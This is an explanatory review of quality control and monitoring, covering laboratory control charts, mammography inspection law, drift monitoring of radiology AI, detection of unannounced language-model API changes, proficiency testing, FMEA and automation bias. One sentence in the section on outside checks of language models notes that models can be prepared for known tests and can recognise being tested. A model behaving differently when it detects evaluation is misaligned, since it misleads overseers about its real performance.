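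Westgard and Bayat (2025), in *Reply to Christelli et al*, objected that rules detect errors and should not be expected to make an analyser more precise. For one of the five proteins, they calculated that the new rules raised the chance of detecting a critical error from 15% to 69% and the rate of false rejections from 1% to 3%.

The reply is right about what to measure, but its figures come from a model of control results that fits the laboratory's experience badly. If each of the five tests falsely rejected 3% of its runs, the technicians would have had a false alarm about one day in seven. Cristelli and colleagues describe at least one broken rule per day and relatively frequent long series of results on one side of the mean. Either the analyser really was shifting, or the model was wrong about how a stable analyser behaves.

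Vandra (2026), in *Investigating the Variable Component of the Systematic Error, a Neglected Error Parameter*, argues for a version of the second explanation. The usual calculations treat a method's bias as constant until something breaks. In practice it jumps a little at every calibration and creeps as the reagents age. An SD estimated over months includes these movements:

long-term SD² = short-term SD² + (SD of the bias)²

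According to Vandra, the long-term SD is typically 1.5 to 2 times the short-term SD, so a laboratory that uses the long-term figure and believes its limits are at 3 SD has really set them at 4.5 to 6 short-term SDs. As evidence, Vandra describes charts with no result outside 2 SD in a month. If the SD were correct, the chance of this happening in 180 measurements would be about 0.02%.

This would account for both sets of observations. Limits that are too wide produce too few alarms from single results, while a small jump at calibration puts most of the following results on one side of the mean and sets off 10x repeatedly. Vandra's remedy is to draw the limits from the short-term SD and to follow the bias as it moves, so that staff can predict when it will become unacceptable. The drawback would be more alarms for changes too small to matter or to correct, which is one reason laboratories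 include long-term variation in their limits. The argument is largely theoretical, with simulations and examples from one Romanian hospital, and nobody has yet compared the two approaches by counting the real errors each one catches. Until someone does, laboratories should probably use the percentages in the table above to compare rules, not as a forecast.

### Digital mammography and how often to test

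Daily testing suits a laboratory analyser, which consumes reagents and needs frequent calibration, but it may not suit a machine that hardly changes. The best evidence comes from DMIST, a large US trial that compared digital with film mammography in the early 2000s. Because hospitals had little experience of digital machines, physicists tested them more often than film machines and in every way they could think of. *Quality control for digital mammography* (Yaffe, Bloomquist and colleagues, 2006) then examined which of the tests had been worth doing.

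Many tests produced no failures in 24 months. The machines passed all 396 measurements of how well the X-ray beam penetrated metal and all 335 tests of the X-ray tube's output. When a machine did fail, it generally failed suddenly, without a gradual decline that earlier tests could have caught. Technologists and physicists also produced more than 5,700 daily images of the standard phantom, which contains imitation fibres, specks and masses. Only 57 failed, and 37 of those had faults, such as a blank picture, that anyone could have seen in an image of a plain slab of plastic.

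Yaffe and colleagues recommended dropping several tests and doing most of the physicist's tests once a year. Technologists would image a simple phantom every week, and physicists would investigate in detail only after a failed phantom test or a repair.

When machines never fail a test, the reason may be the test rather than the machines, though the test is not necessarily useless. Yaffe and colleagues concluded that the standard phantom, designed for film, was too easy for digital machines. The machines in the trial may also have performed better than they would elsewhere, because manufacturers had reason to take special care of machines at demonstration sites. The tests of the X-ray beam are more convincing, since the measurements varied by only about 3% and the researchers were willing to tighten the limit to 6%.

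How often to test depends on how a tool fails. If its performance declines slowly, staff can work out how long it will take to reach the limit and test a few times before then. A sudden failure gives no such warning and, if it happens at a random moment, goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average. A clinic that sees 30 women a day, five days a week, would see about 75 women before a weekly test caught the failure, and nearly 4,000 before a yearly test did. A yearly test therefore gives almost no protection against sudden failure, however thorough it is. A quick, crude test every day or week protects better, provided that it detects the faults that actually occur.

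Staff may notice a sudden failure without any test. Yaffe and colleagues point out that this is less likely with digital machines, because image processing can hide a fault that would have darkened a film. The problem is worse with AI models, whose output usually looks just as polished when it is wrong.

### What can change around a fixed model

A radiology model that nobody updates will give essentially the same output for the same image in ten years' time, but the hospital around it changes. These changes can cause two kinds of drift. In data drift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see older patients. In concept drift, the distribution of right answers for a given input, P(*y*|*x*), changes. For example, if a new guideline calls for follow-up of smaller lung nodules, the right answer for the same image may change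 from "no action" to "follow up".

A hospital can chart a model's error rate, much as a laboratory charts its results on a control sample, but only if it knows the right answers. For most patients, the hospital learns them late or never. A decline is even harder to detect when the disease is rare. If ten patients a month have the disease and the model's detection rate falls from 90% to 80%, the model will miss, on average, one more patient a month, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

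A hospital that doesn't have the right answers can still monitor a model's inputs and outputs. For example, suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who do not. If 10% of patients have the disease, the model flags 18% of all patients, and half of the flags are right. If only 2% have the disease, the model flags about 12% of patients, and only 16% of the flags are right. A chart of the outputs would show the drop in flags, but someone would have to find out whether the patients, the scanner or the model's behaviour had changed. Neither the input nor the output charts would show a change after the new nodule guideline.

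### Monitoring AI in radiology departments

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself to process more than 10,000 sets of images a week. Most of the algorithms outline organs or improve images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic has monitored them since 2024. Software sends an alert when an algorithm crashes, analysts check control charts every week, and the team responsible for the algorithms reviews each one once a year.

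The number of runs per week was the simplest measure and among the most useful. For two algorithms it fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description that the MRI scanner attached to its images, so the routing software no longer recognised them. In the other, a change in the computer systems had cut the algorithm off, and the clinic retired it because another model, already in use for other purposes, could replace it. Before the clinic monitored run counts, it often learned of such problems from radiologists who were waiting for results.

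A third problem took longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and brain had begun to crash more often, and each crash looked like a separate case. At the annual review, analysts pooled the crashes and found that many involved a new type of CT scanner, which often produced larger images with thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. This data drift slowed specialists down, because they needed a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries from scratch, compared with 19 when they could start from the algorithm's version.

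In all these cases the algorithm produced no output, which is the easiest kind of failure to detect. The clinic relies mainly on staff to find incorrect output by reviewing the results and reporting errors. For three algorithms, it also keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected during their ordinary work, which gives it known right answers.

Few radiology departments monitor their AI tools closely. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the US and Europe in 2024. Ten were not monitoring AI at all, mostly because their projects were still at the trial stage. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, and only one radiologist described using software to read the reports. Many had no time set aside for monitoring. Some departments had given users a button to record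 whether they agreed with the AI, but one radiologist objected that people tend to click it for errors and not for normal cases, which biases the record. Chow and colleagues chose people with an interest in AI, so ordinary departments were probably doing less.

A British company, Newton's Tree, sells a platform that could take over some of this work. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested the company's monitoring system at two National Health Service trusts. They ran 1,462 stored chest X-rays through two commercial AI products and tracked three things that could be measured without knowing the correct answers.

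Software checked the tool's inputs by flagging X-rays that looked unlike the rest. At one site it flagged 78 of 898 X-rays, and most of the 78 had real problems such as poor positioning.

The researchers monitored the outputs with a cumulative sum chart, which detects small, lasting changes better than single limits do. Each X-ray raises or lowers a running total, depending on whether the AI reports a finding and how likely that was for a patient of that age and sex. If the expected probability is 10% and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, to about 18%, a positive output adds ln(0.182/0.10) = 0.60 and a negative one adds ln(0.818/0.90) = −0.10. The total tends to fall if nothing has changed, but if the odds have doubled it climbs by an average of about 0.03 per X-ray until it crosses a limit. Four findings, including masses in the centre of the chest, set off an alarm, though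 neither product had changed during the study. The limits gave each chart a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 40 charts would produce two on average, and some of the four alarms may have been due to chance.

The researchers also tracked how often readers agreed with the AI over ten sessions. Agreement stayed level at one site and rose at the other, by the equivalent of going from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last. The rise might have been automation bias, or the readers might have learned that the AI was usually right. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these explanations without known answers. Automation bias is plausible because the readers at the second site were more junior and fitted the sessions around their clinical work, but there were only four of them and none crossed the limits on an individual chart.

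The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers went to collect the second site's data too late, so they could report on inputs and outputs for only one site. Two of the study's twelve authors work for Newton's Tree. The results show that a hospital can run such a system, but not yet that the system would catch a harmful change.

### Version changes in language models

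A language model that scientists use over the internet may change from one day to the next, a problem that the radiologists in these studies did not have. Companies release new versions under new names, but they also adjust a model's instructions, software and hardware without changing its name.

The nearest equivalent to control material is a fixed set of reference tasks with known answers. A research group can take the examples it used to test the model before adopting it and rerun them with the same instructions after every known version change. It should also rerun them between those changes. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, recommends continuous testing because an unannounced update does not produce an error message.

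Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the group has to measure this variation before it can set limits. Suppose it has 100 tasks. The model always gets 70 right and always gets 10 wrong, and on the other 20 it is right half the time. Its average score is 80. Only those 20 tasks contribute to the variation between runs. The SD is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks, where *p* is the model's chance of getting a task right, so here it is √(20 × 0.25) ≈ 2.2. With limits at 3 SD, a score below 73 is a sign of change. Averaging four runs halves the SD and raises the lower limit to about 77. The group does not know each *p*, so it estimates the SD by repeating the whole set, as a laboratory does with its control.

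The total score can hide a change. If a new version fails ten tasks that the old one always got right, and solves the ten that the old one always got wrong, the score will still be 80. The group should also look for individual tasks whose results have flipped. Like control material, reference tasks may not respond to a change the way real requests do.

Unannounced changes are common enough to justify the effort of monitoring. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which companies serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the model's possible next words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for larger shifts than usual. They found 37 suspected changes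 that nobody had announced, at seven of the ten providers. One provider, Fireworks, averaged about two changes per endpoint per year.

In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At 2025 prices, using it for hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions. But it detects harmless changes in hardware as readily as harmful ones in the model, and only 23% of the endpoints on a large marketplace provided the probabilities it needs.

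A newer method works without them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for prompts to which a model gives two possible next words almost equal probability. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always produce the same word, but these sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model makes one of the two words disappear. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them.

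In some cases, the cause of a change became known. Three times in 2025, changes to the instructions for Grok, xAI's model, reached its users. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's systems degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A fault that affects only some requests is hard to catch with reference tasks. If the affected requests succeeded half as often as usual, the average score in the example above would fall from 80 to about 74, and a single run would have roughly an even chance of missing the drop. It is sensible to use one of the cheap methods every day and, whenever it detects a change, run the reference tasks to check whether the change matters for the group's work.

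If the tasks do show a decline, the group, like a laboratory whose control has failed, has to review the work it did since the last good run and repeat some of it, starting with the most recent. It can do this only if it kept a dated record of which results came from the model.

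## Outside inspection and comparison between sites

A control chart compares a machine with its own past, so it will show nothing wrong if staff set the machine up badly and then keep it steady. Mammography clinics had this problem when they used X-ray film. Each morning a technologist developed a test film and compared its darkness with a level the clinic had set earlier. But Spelic, Kaczmarek and colleagues point out in *United States radiological health activities* (2007) that this level could be arbitrary. A film processor that had always under-developed its films would pass every day, and the clinic might make up for the pale images by giving women more radiation.

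An inspector who brings a standard from outside can find this fault. Inspectors working for the FDA exposed a test film to a calibrated amount of light and ran it through the clinic's processor. They compared the result with film of the same type developed in the FDA's reference processor. A score of 100 meant that the processor worked as the film's manufacturer intended, and anything below 80 failed. In 1995 about a quarter of the standard processors they tested scored below 90.

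### From a voluntary scheme to a law

In 1985 the FDA and state radiation officials surveyed US mammography clinics and found that image quality and radiation dose varied widely, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005). According to the American College of Radiology's magazine, the *ACR Bulletin* (2023), 36% of clinics had unacceptable images, but the magazine cites a 2012 review of a history book for this figure. Spelic's 2003 article for the FDA gives the survey's average image score but no failure rate. The 36% is therefore second-hand, and it is unclear what counted as unacceptable.

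The College began a voluntary accreditation programme in 1987. According to *Mammography Quality Standards Act*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1998), 28% of first-time applicants failed, although they had presumably expected to pass. By 1992 the College had fully accredited 4,662 of an estimated 11,000 clinics, without inspecting them on site. In Michigan, which passed its own law in 1989, the share of machines failing an image test fell from 34% to 16%, but 11% of accredited machines still failed on reinspection. Television reporters found that half of the clinics they visited falsely claimed to be accredited.

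Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in October 1992. From October 1994 almost every clinic needed accreditation and an FDA certificate to operate legally. An accrediting body, usually the College, reviews images of patients and of a phantom every three years. Each year a medical physicist surveys the equipment, and a government inspector visits at the clinic's expense. A clinic with the most serious violations gets a warning letter and has 15 working days to respond. The FDA can also fine a clinic, make it notify patients or withdraw its certificate.

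### What the inspector does

The inspector's phantom is a plastic block that absorbs X-rays like a breast compressed to 4.2 cm. A wax insert holds 16 objects: six fibres, five groups of specks that imitate calcium deposits, and five masses that imitate tumours. At a clinic that uses film, the inspector X-rays the block with its usual settings, develops the film and counts the visible objects.

To pass, the film must be dark enough for good contrast and show at least four fibres, three speck groups and three masses. The inspector first deducts points for artefacts, which are false marks from dust, the processor or other equipment. If the film shows too few objects, the inspector scores a second film before citing the clinic.

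The phantom image depends on the X-ray machine, the film, the processor and the darkroom, so the FDA treats it as a test of the whole system. After a failed test, staff have to check each part to find the cause.

The inspector also reads the clinic's records. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *FDA's Mammography Inspections* (1997) that 88% of the most serious violations in the first year of inspections concerned staff who did not fully meet the qualification standards. It also found faults in the inspections. Inspectors could carry out the phantom test in different ways, and the number of violations varied considerably from state to state. Nobody could tell how much of this variation came from the clinics and how much from the inspectors.

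### Did the clinics improve?

Spelic and colleagues compared the inspections of 1995 with those of January to September 2006.

| Measure | 1995 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Average phantom score, out of 16 | 11.5 | 12.4 |
| Standard processors that under-developed film | 4.0% | 0.03% |
| Darkrooms with fog above the limit | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Phantom images with artefacts | 60% | 70% |
| Average radiation dose (milligray) | 1.51 | 1.78 |
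| Standard deviation of dose (milligray) | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The dose varied less between clinics in 2006 than in 1995, with the standard deviation falling from 28% of the average to 19%. Inspectors measured the doses themselves in 1995 and copied them from physicists' reports in 2006, but an FDA comparison found the two methods equivalent.

The dose was higher partly because clinics were making darker films, which have better contrast but need more radiation. Clinics had also largely stopped using a slower developing method that needed less radiation, after a manufacturer discontinued the film made for it. The average dose remained well below the legal limit of 3 milligray.

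The rise in artefacts is harder to explain. Better contrast may have made existing marks easier to see, or more experienced inspectors may have noticed more of them. Digital machines, which made up about a tenth of those inspected in 2006, do not account for the rise, because they had artefacts in only 30% of images, compared with 73% for film. Most of the artefacts looked like specks, which radiologists look for as a possible sign of cancer.

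### Did the law cause the improvement?

The comparison between 1995 and 2006 can't show what the law achieved. The 1995 figures date from after the accreditation deadline, when clinics had already prepared. Equipment improved over the following decade, and no group of US clinics stayed outside the system for comparison. The number of clinics also fell from about 10,000 to 8,800. If the weakest closed, the average would have risen without any other clinic improving, though the law might deserve some credit for that too.

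GAO's *Mammography Services* (1997) reports that 89% of clinics passed the phantom test in 1992 and 98% in 1995. But scores were already rising before the law passed. In Spelic's survey figures, which do not deduct points for artefacts, the average was 7.8 in 1985, 10.3 in 1988, 11.2 in 1992 and 11.9 in 1995. It rose by about 0.23 points a year both from 1988 to 1992 and from 1992 to 1995, so the scores show no sign of faster improvement after the law passed. The rises before 1992 are uncertain, however, because the surveyors changed the phantom or its insert between the first three surveys.

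Darkroom fog provides better evidence that the law worked. In 1992, 62% of US clinics exceeded the limit that later became law, and by 1995 only 11% of the darkrooms inspected did. Canada, where the US law did not apply, makes a rough comparison group. *National Survey of Canadian Mammographic Facilities* (Symonds 1997) covers 338 clinics surveyed with the FDA's methods in 1994–95. About half of the 168 clinics with fog measurements exceeded the same limit. Keeping stray light out of a darkroom doesn't require new technology, so better equipment probably doesn't explain the US improvement. The comparison would be stronger with an earlier Canadian figure and measurements from all 338 clinics.

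The Canadian clinics did much better on the phantom test, which 97% passed without deductions for artefacts and 90% passed with them. The law probably made the most difference to simple faults that clinics had neglected, and less to image quality, which was already improving.

### What the phantom misses

A patient is harder to position than a phantom, because the technologist has to get as much of the breast as possible into the image, including the tissue near the chest wall. *From Standard Establishment to Precision Intelligence* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA considers poor positioning the main cause of most defects in mammograms. In 2017, FDA inspections began to include three new questions about how clinics check the quality of their images. Nearly half of the inspections in the first six months found at least one deficiency, according to *FDA Releases Six-Month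 Inspection Data From EQUIP Mammography Quality Initiative* (Imaging Technology News, 2017).

The phantom also reveals little about how well a radiologist interprets the image. After ten years of inspections, the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council found that radiologists' performance was still "quite variable", and that nobody knew whether the law had made them more accurate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* require a radiologist to interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years and to take regular courses. An inspector can check both in the records without learning how often the radiologist is right.

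Some experts told the GAO that radiologists should take proficiency tests or have colleagues review their work. The FDA thought this too difficult and expensive, and preferred each clinic to compare its radiologists' findings with biopsy results. The system therefore still relied on clinics to monitor their own radiologists' interpretations, although self-monitoring had failed for machines. Europe has a similar gap. Du and colleagues cite a survey of 251 breast radiologists in 34 countries. Fewer than a third had to take regular performance tests, though three-quarters thought compulsory tests would improve their skills.

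### Proficiency testing

Clinical laboratories do have to take such tests. In proficiency testing, an outside organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their answers. For blood potassium in the US, it works like this:

1. Three times a year, the organiser sends each laboratory five samples without revealing their values.
2. Staff measure the samples along with those of patients and report the results by a deadline.
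3. The organiser groups the laboratories by method, removes extreme results and usually takes the group's average as the target.
4. A result is acceptable if it is within 0.3 millimoles per litre of the target. The laboratory passes the round if at least four of its five results are acceptable. If it fails two rounds out of three, it may have to stop offering the test.

If a laboratory reports 4.4 for a sample and the group's average is 4.0, the comparison reveals a bias that the laboratory's own control chart may not show. The chart may have been steady all year because staff set its centre line using the same biased analyser. But if every analyser in the group reads 0.4 too high, every laboratory will pass. An organiser can avoid this by taking the target from a more accurate reference method, provided that the processed samples behave like fresh blood.

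Five samples are also too few to identify a mediocre laboratory quickly. If each result independently has a 20% chance of being unacceptable, the laboratory will pass a round 74% of the time and has only a 17% chance of failing at least two of the year's three rounds. Proficiency testing is better at catching a constant bias, which affects all five samples.

The evidence that proficiency testing improves laboratories is much like the evidence for the mammography law. Laboratories have generally produced better results after joining a scheme, but their analysers also improved over the same years. Participation is compulsory for many common tests, so comparable laboratories that did not take part are hard to find. The faults that proficiency testing finds are stronger evidence of its value than any measured effect on patients.

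A laboratory can also pass by handling the test samples more carefully than patients' samples. Staff might recalibrate the analyser first, give the samples to the best technician, or measure each one four times and report the average. If random error puts 10% of single measurements outside the limit, averaging four reduces that to about 0.1%. Patients' samples are measured only once, so 10% of their results will still be outside the limit.

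US rules require laboratories to have their usual staff analyze test samples in the usual way and the usual number of times. Laboratories may not discuss results with each other before the deadline or send the samples elsewhere for testing. These rules are hard to enforce because the staff know which samples are tests. Disguising the samples as patients' samples is more reliable. The US Centers for Disease Control did this with 13 drug-testing laboratories in a study published in 1985. Many missed drugs that were present, and the researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests. But blind testing is expensive, since someone has to invent patients and get a clinic to submit the samples.

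### Outside checks on radiology AI

Outside checks on AI in radiology are newer and mostly voluntary. In 2024 the American College of Radiology launched ARCH-AI, a programme that recognises departments for managing their AI tools well. To be recognised, a department must keep an inventory of its tools, put a group in charge of them, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. The programme could help departments that do no monitoring, but it assesses their procedures and does not measure the tools' accuracy.

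The College also runs a registry called Assess-AI, which collects AI outputs and radiologists' reports from many sites. It compares the two and shows each department how its results differ from those elsewhere. If a department's tool suddenly disagrees with radiologists more often than the same tool does at other sites, the department has good reason to investigate.

High agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases at two hospitals, and the radiologists never reject a correct result. At one hospital they catch 80% of the tool's errors, so they disagree with it in 8% of cases. At the other they catch only 20% and disagree in 2%. The second hospital looks better in the registry, although its radiologists are over-relying on the tool. Detecting this would require independent evidence of the correct diagnosis, such as biopsies or later scans.

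Sending the same test images to every hospital could reveal a wrong version or a faulty installation, but it would miss the kind of data drift that the Mayo Clinic found after it began using a new type of scanner. The test images bypass the local scanners and patients, so a fixed model should give nearly the same answers everywhere. The test would be more useful if local radiologists interpreted the images with the tool's help, because it would then cover how they use it.

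### Outside checks on language models

Several organisations test language models independently of the companies that make them. Epoch AI compares models on benchmarks and on its own work. METR, a US non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute focuses on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Independent testers can choose tasks that a developer would rather avoid and can test competing models with the same method.

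These organisations have less authority than a mammography inspector. They usually need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model or examine its training, and they cannot withdraw a certificate from a model that does badly. They also test the model with their own instructions and software, and they do not visit the groups that use it. They therefore cannot see whether a chemistry group gets much worse results because it gives the model different tools or accepts its answers without checking them. Special handling is a risk here too, because a developer can prepare a model for a known test, and some models can recognise that they are being tested.

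Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, observe that no shared benchmarks exist for how often AI research tools invent references, misjudge earlier work or verify claims correctly. They propose that publishers, professional societies and tool developers create these benchmarks together. Until then, they want each research tool to come with a short statement of its intended use, test results and known limitations. Such a statement would help a scientist choose a tool, but like a manufacturer's specification, it would not show how well the tool works when a particular group uses it.

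Research groups could adapt proficiency testing to find out whether they do worse than others using the same model, which neither a benchmark nor their own records can show. An organiser would send the same unpublished tasks to many groups, and each would complete them with its usual model, instructions and checks. The organiser would then compare the results of groups that used the same model.

The main difficulty would be deciding which answers to count as right. The groups' average would be a poor target if most of them used the same few models and shared those models' errors. Expert opinion is not always reliable either. Dougherty and Kiesler cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on 43. The organiser could start with tasks whose answers are certain, such as finding invented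 references in a list or errors deliberately put into an analysis. A group that did well on these would have good evidence that it catches such errors, but little evidence of how well it judges whether a new idea is worth pursuing.

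## Teaching users how the tool fails

A research group that does badly in a proficiency test still has to learn to catch the errors it missed. Hospital staff have to do the same with scanners and treatment machines. They list the ways a machine can fail, rank the failures by risk and learn what the common ones look like.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for military and industrial equipment. In 2016, Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine adapted it to radiotherapy. The group's scoring system is now the most common way to rank risks in the field, according to *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026).

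Staff begin by mapping every step from the first scan to the last treatment. At each step they ask what could go wrong, why, and what would happen to the patient. For example, someone might transfer another patient's images between computers, and the department might then plan treatment for the wrong person. At the hospital described in *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine*, 15 people took part, including doctors, physicists, nurses and one observer with no clinical role. They drew on records of past incidents as well as their own experience.

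Staff then score each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence (how often it happens), severity (how much harm it does) and detectability, where 10 means hardest to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number. The table gives five of the ten highest-scoring failures from *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, an analysis of a program that plans radiotherapy automatically.

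| Failure | Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program puts the centre of the beams in the wrong place | Other markers on the patient | 7 | 9 | 8 | 504 |
| Program sets the beam-shaping jaws badly | Algorithm error | 10 | 7 | 6 | 420 |
| Doctor does not review the plan fully | Human error | 3 | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| CT scan covers too small an area | Human error | 5 | 8 | 7 | 280 |
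| Nobody changes the prescription from its default | Human error | 4 | 9 | 7 | 252 |

An incomplete review is the rarest of these failures, but it has the highest possible scores for severity and detectability, presumably because the review is supposed to catch the others. The catalogue should therefore include over-reliance as well as the program's faults.

The scores also suggest where a check would help. If a new check lowered the detectability score for a misplaced beam centre from 8 to 2, the product would fall from 504 to 126, even though the program would make the mistake just as often.

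The product is a crude measure of risk. Scores of 10, 2 and 5 give 100, and so do scores of 2, 10 and 5, but the first failure is a frequent nuisance and the second might kill someone. Car manufacturers' associations have revised the method in response to such problems, and radiotherapy physicists are trying a version that gives more weight to severity. Departments also define the scales differently, so *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) advises against analysing their pooled scores. A department's list of failures and causes is probably more useful to other departments than its scores.

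### Recognising artefacts by their cause

Imaging staff learn to work backwards from a false mark in an image to whatever produced it:

- *Rings* on a CT image usually come from the detector, which rotates around the patient with the X-ray tube. One badly calibrated element misreads every ray that passes at a certain distance from the centre of rotation, and the errors add up to a circle. Staff recalibrate the detector.
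- *Streaks* often come from metal. A hip implant absorbs most of the X-rays that hit it, so the software has too little signal along those lines and draws bright and dark bands. Staff can change the scan settings or use software that corrects for metal.
- *Doubled or blurred edges* suggest that the patient moved. Staff repeat the scan or make it faster.
- *Misplaced anatomy* on an MRI scan, such as an arm that appears on the wrong side of the chest, suggests that the field of view was too small. Staff enlarge it.

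Staff can test their diagnosis by scanning a cylinder of water. A ring from a faulty detector will still appear, but streaks from an implant will not. The lessons also stay useful for a long time, because metal will absorb X-rays in newer scanners too.

Some imaging artefacts resemble disease. The aorta moves with each heartbeat, and on a CT scan the movement can look like a tear in its wall. A radiologist who knows this can repeat the scan in time with the heartbeat before sending the patient to surgery.

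### Automation bias in mammography

Knowing how a tool fails does not help users much if they stop looking for failures. Researchers divide the errors that result from automation bias into omission errors, in which the user overlooks a problem because the tool gave no alert, and commission errors, in which the user follows a wrong recommendation.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

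Because the radiologists saw a suggestion every time, the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The suggestions were also wrong much more often than a hospital would probably tolerate.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a newer experiment that included unaided readings for comparison. The 60 mammograms included 14 false negatives and 14 false positives. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers' median detection rate was 39% with AI and 71% without it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at these cases.

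### Meeting failures during training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing failures protects people better than a warning does. The researchers taught engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. All of them were warned that the aid might fail. For about half of the 23 students in the analysis, it also missed two of the ten faults in training.

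In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had apparently learned about as much from one failure as the second had from training.

Finally, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which about three-quarters of the students accepted, and the training made almost no difference. In an earlier experiment by the same group, wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of the tool. The groups of participants were very small, but the results of the two experiments support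 each other.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, repeated the test of wrong diagnoses with 88 students. At the end of the session, two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis that day accepted another, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen one. Whether the aid had been right five times or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

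Five of those 11 students had opened all the readings needed to spot the mistake, but four of the five seemed not to have fully taken in what they saw. Requiring users to open the evidence will therefore not always make them check it.

### Warnings and courses

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The results for missed alarms and wrong diagnoses suggest that they may still reduce it. A warning costs much less than a training session, and its wording may affect how well it works.

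In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 university students diagnose an imaginary disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a picture. The task was easy enough to do without help. An AI system offered advice on 60 pictures and was always wrong about the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. One group of students heard nothing about its accuracy, another heard that 80% of its advice was correct, and a third group heard that 20% of it was wrong.

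The students with no information misclassified 29% of the ten pictures, compared with 20% for those who heard "80% correct" and 13% for those who heard "20% wrong". Only the difference between 29% and 13% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted task, so the advantage of the negative wording is uncertain.

Asked afterwards how often the AI had been wrong, the uninformed students estimated 22% on average, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates. Overrating the AI therefore does not explain why they followed it. They knew roughly how often it failed but did not apply that knowledge to the pictures on which it failed.

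In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, students who received a warning with the AI's advice still made more errors than students who worked without AI. A warning can reduce the harm a biased tool does, but the tool may still not be worth using.

Doctors who have taken a course on AI can still follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a language model's output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained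 them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been larger. The trial shows that the course did not fully protect physicians from bad advice, but because every participant had taken the course, we can't tell whether it helped.

### Better judgement or less reliance?

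People who accept fewer wrong outputs after training may just be accepting fewer outputs overall. To find out, researchers need to know how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. The difference between these rates measures discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and is zero for someone who accepts outputs at random.

| Study and condition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap (points) |
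|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute: no information | 95% | 29% | 66 |
| Vicente and Matute: told "20% wrong" | 93% | 13% | 80 |
| He and colleagues: before the exercise | 38% | 36% | 2 |
| He and colleagues: after the exercise | 30% | 39% | −9 |

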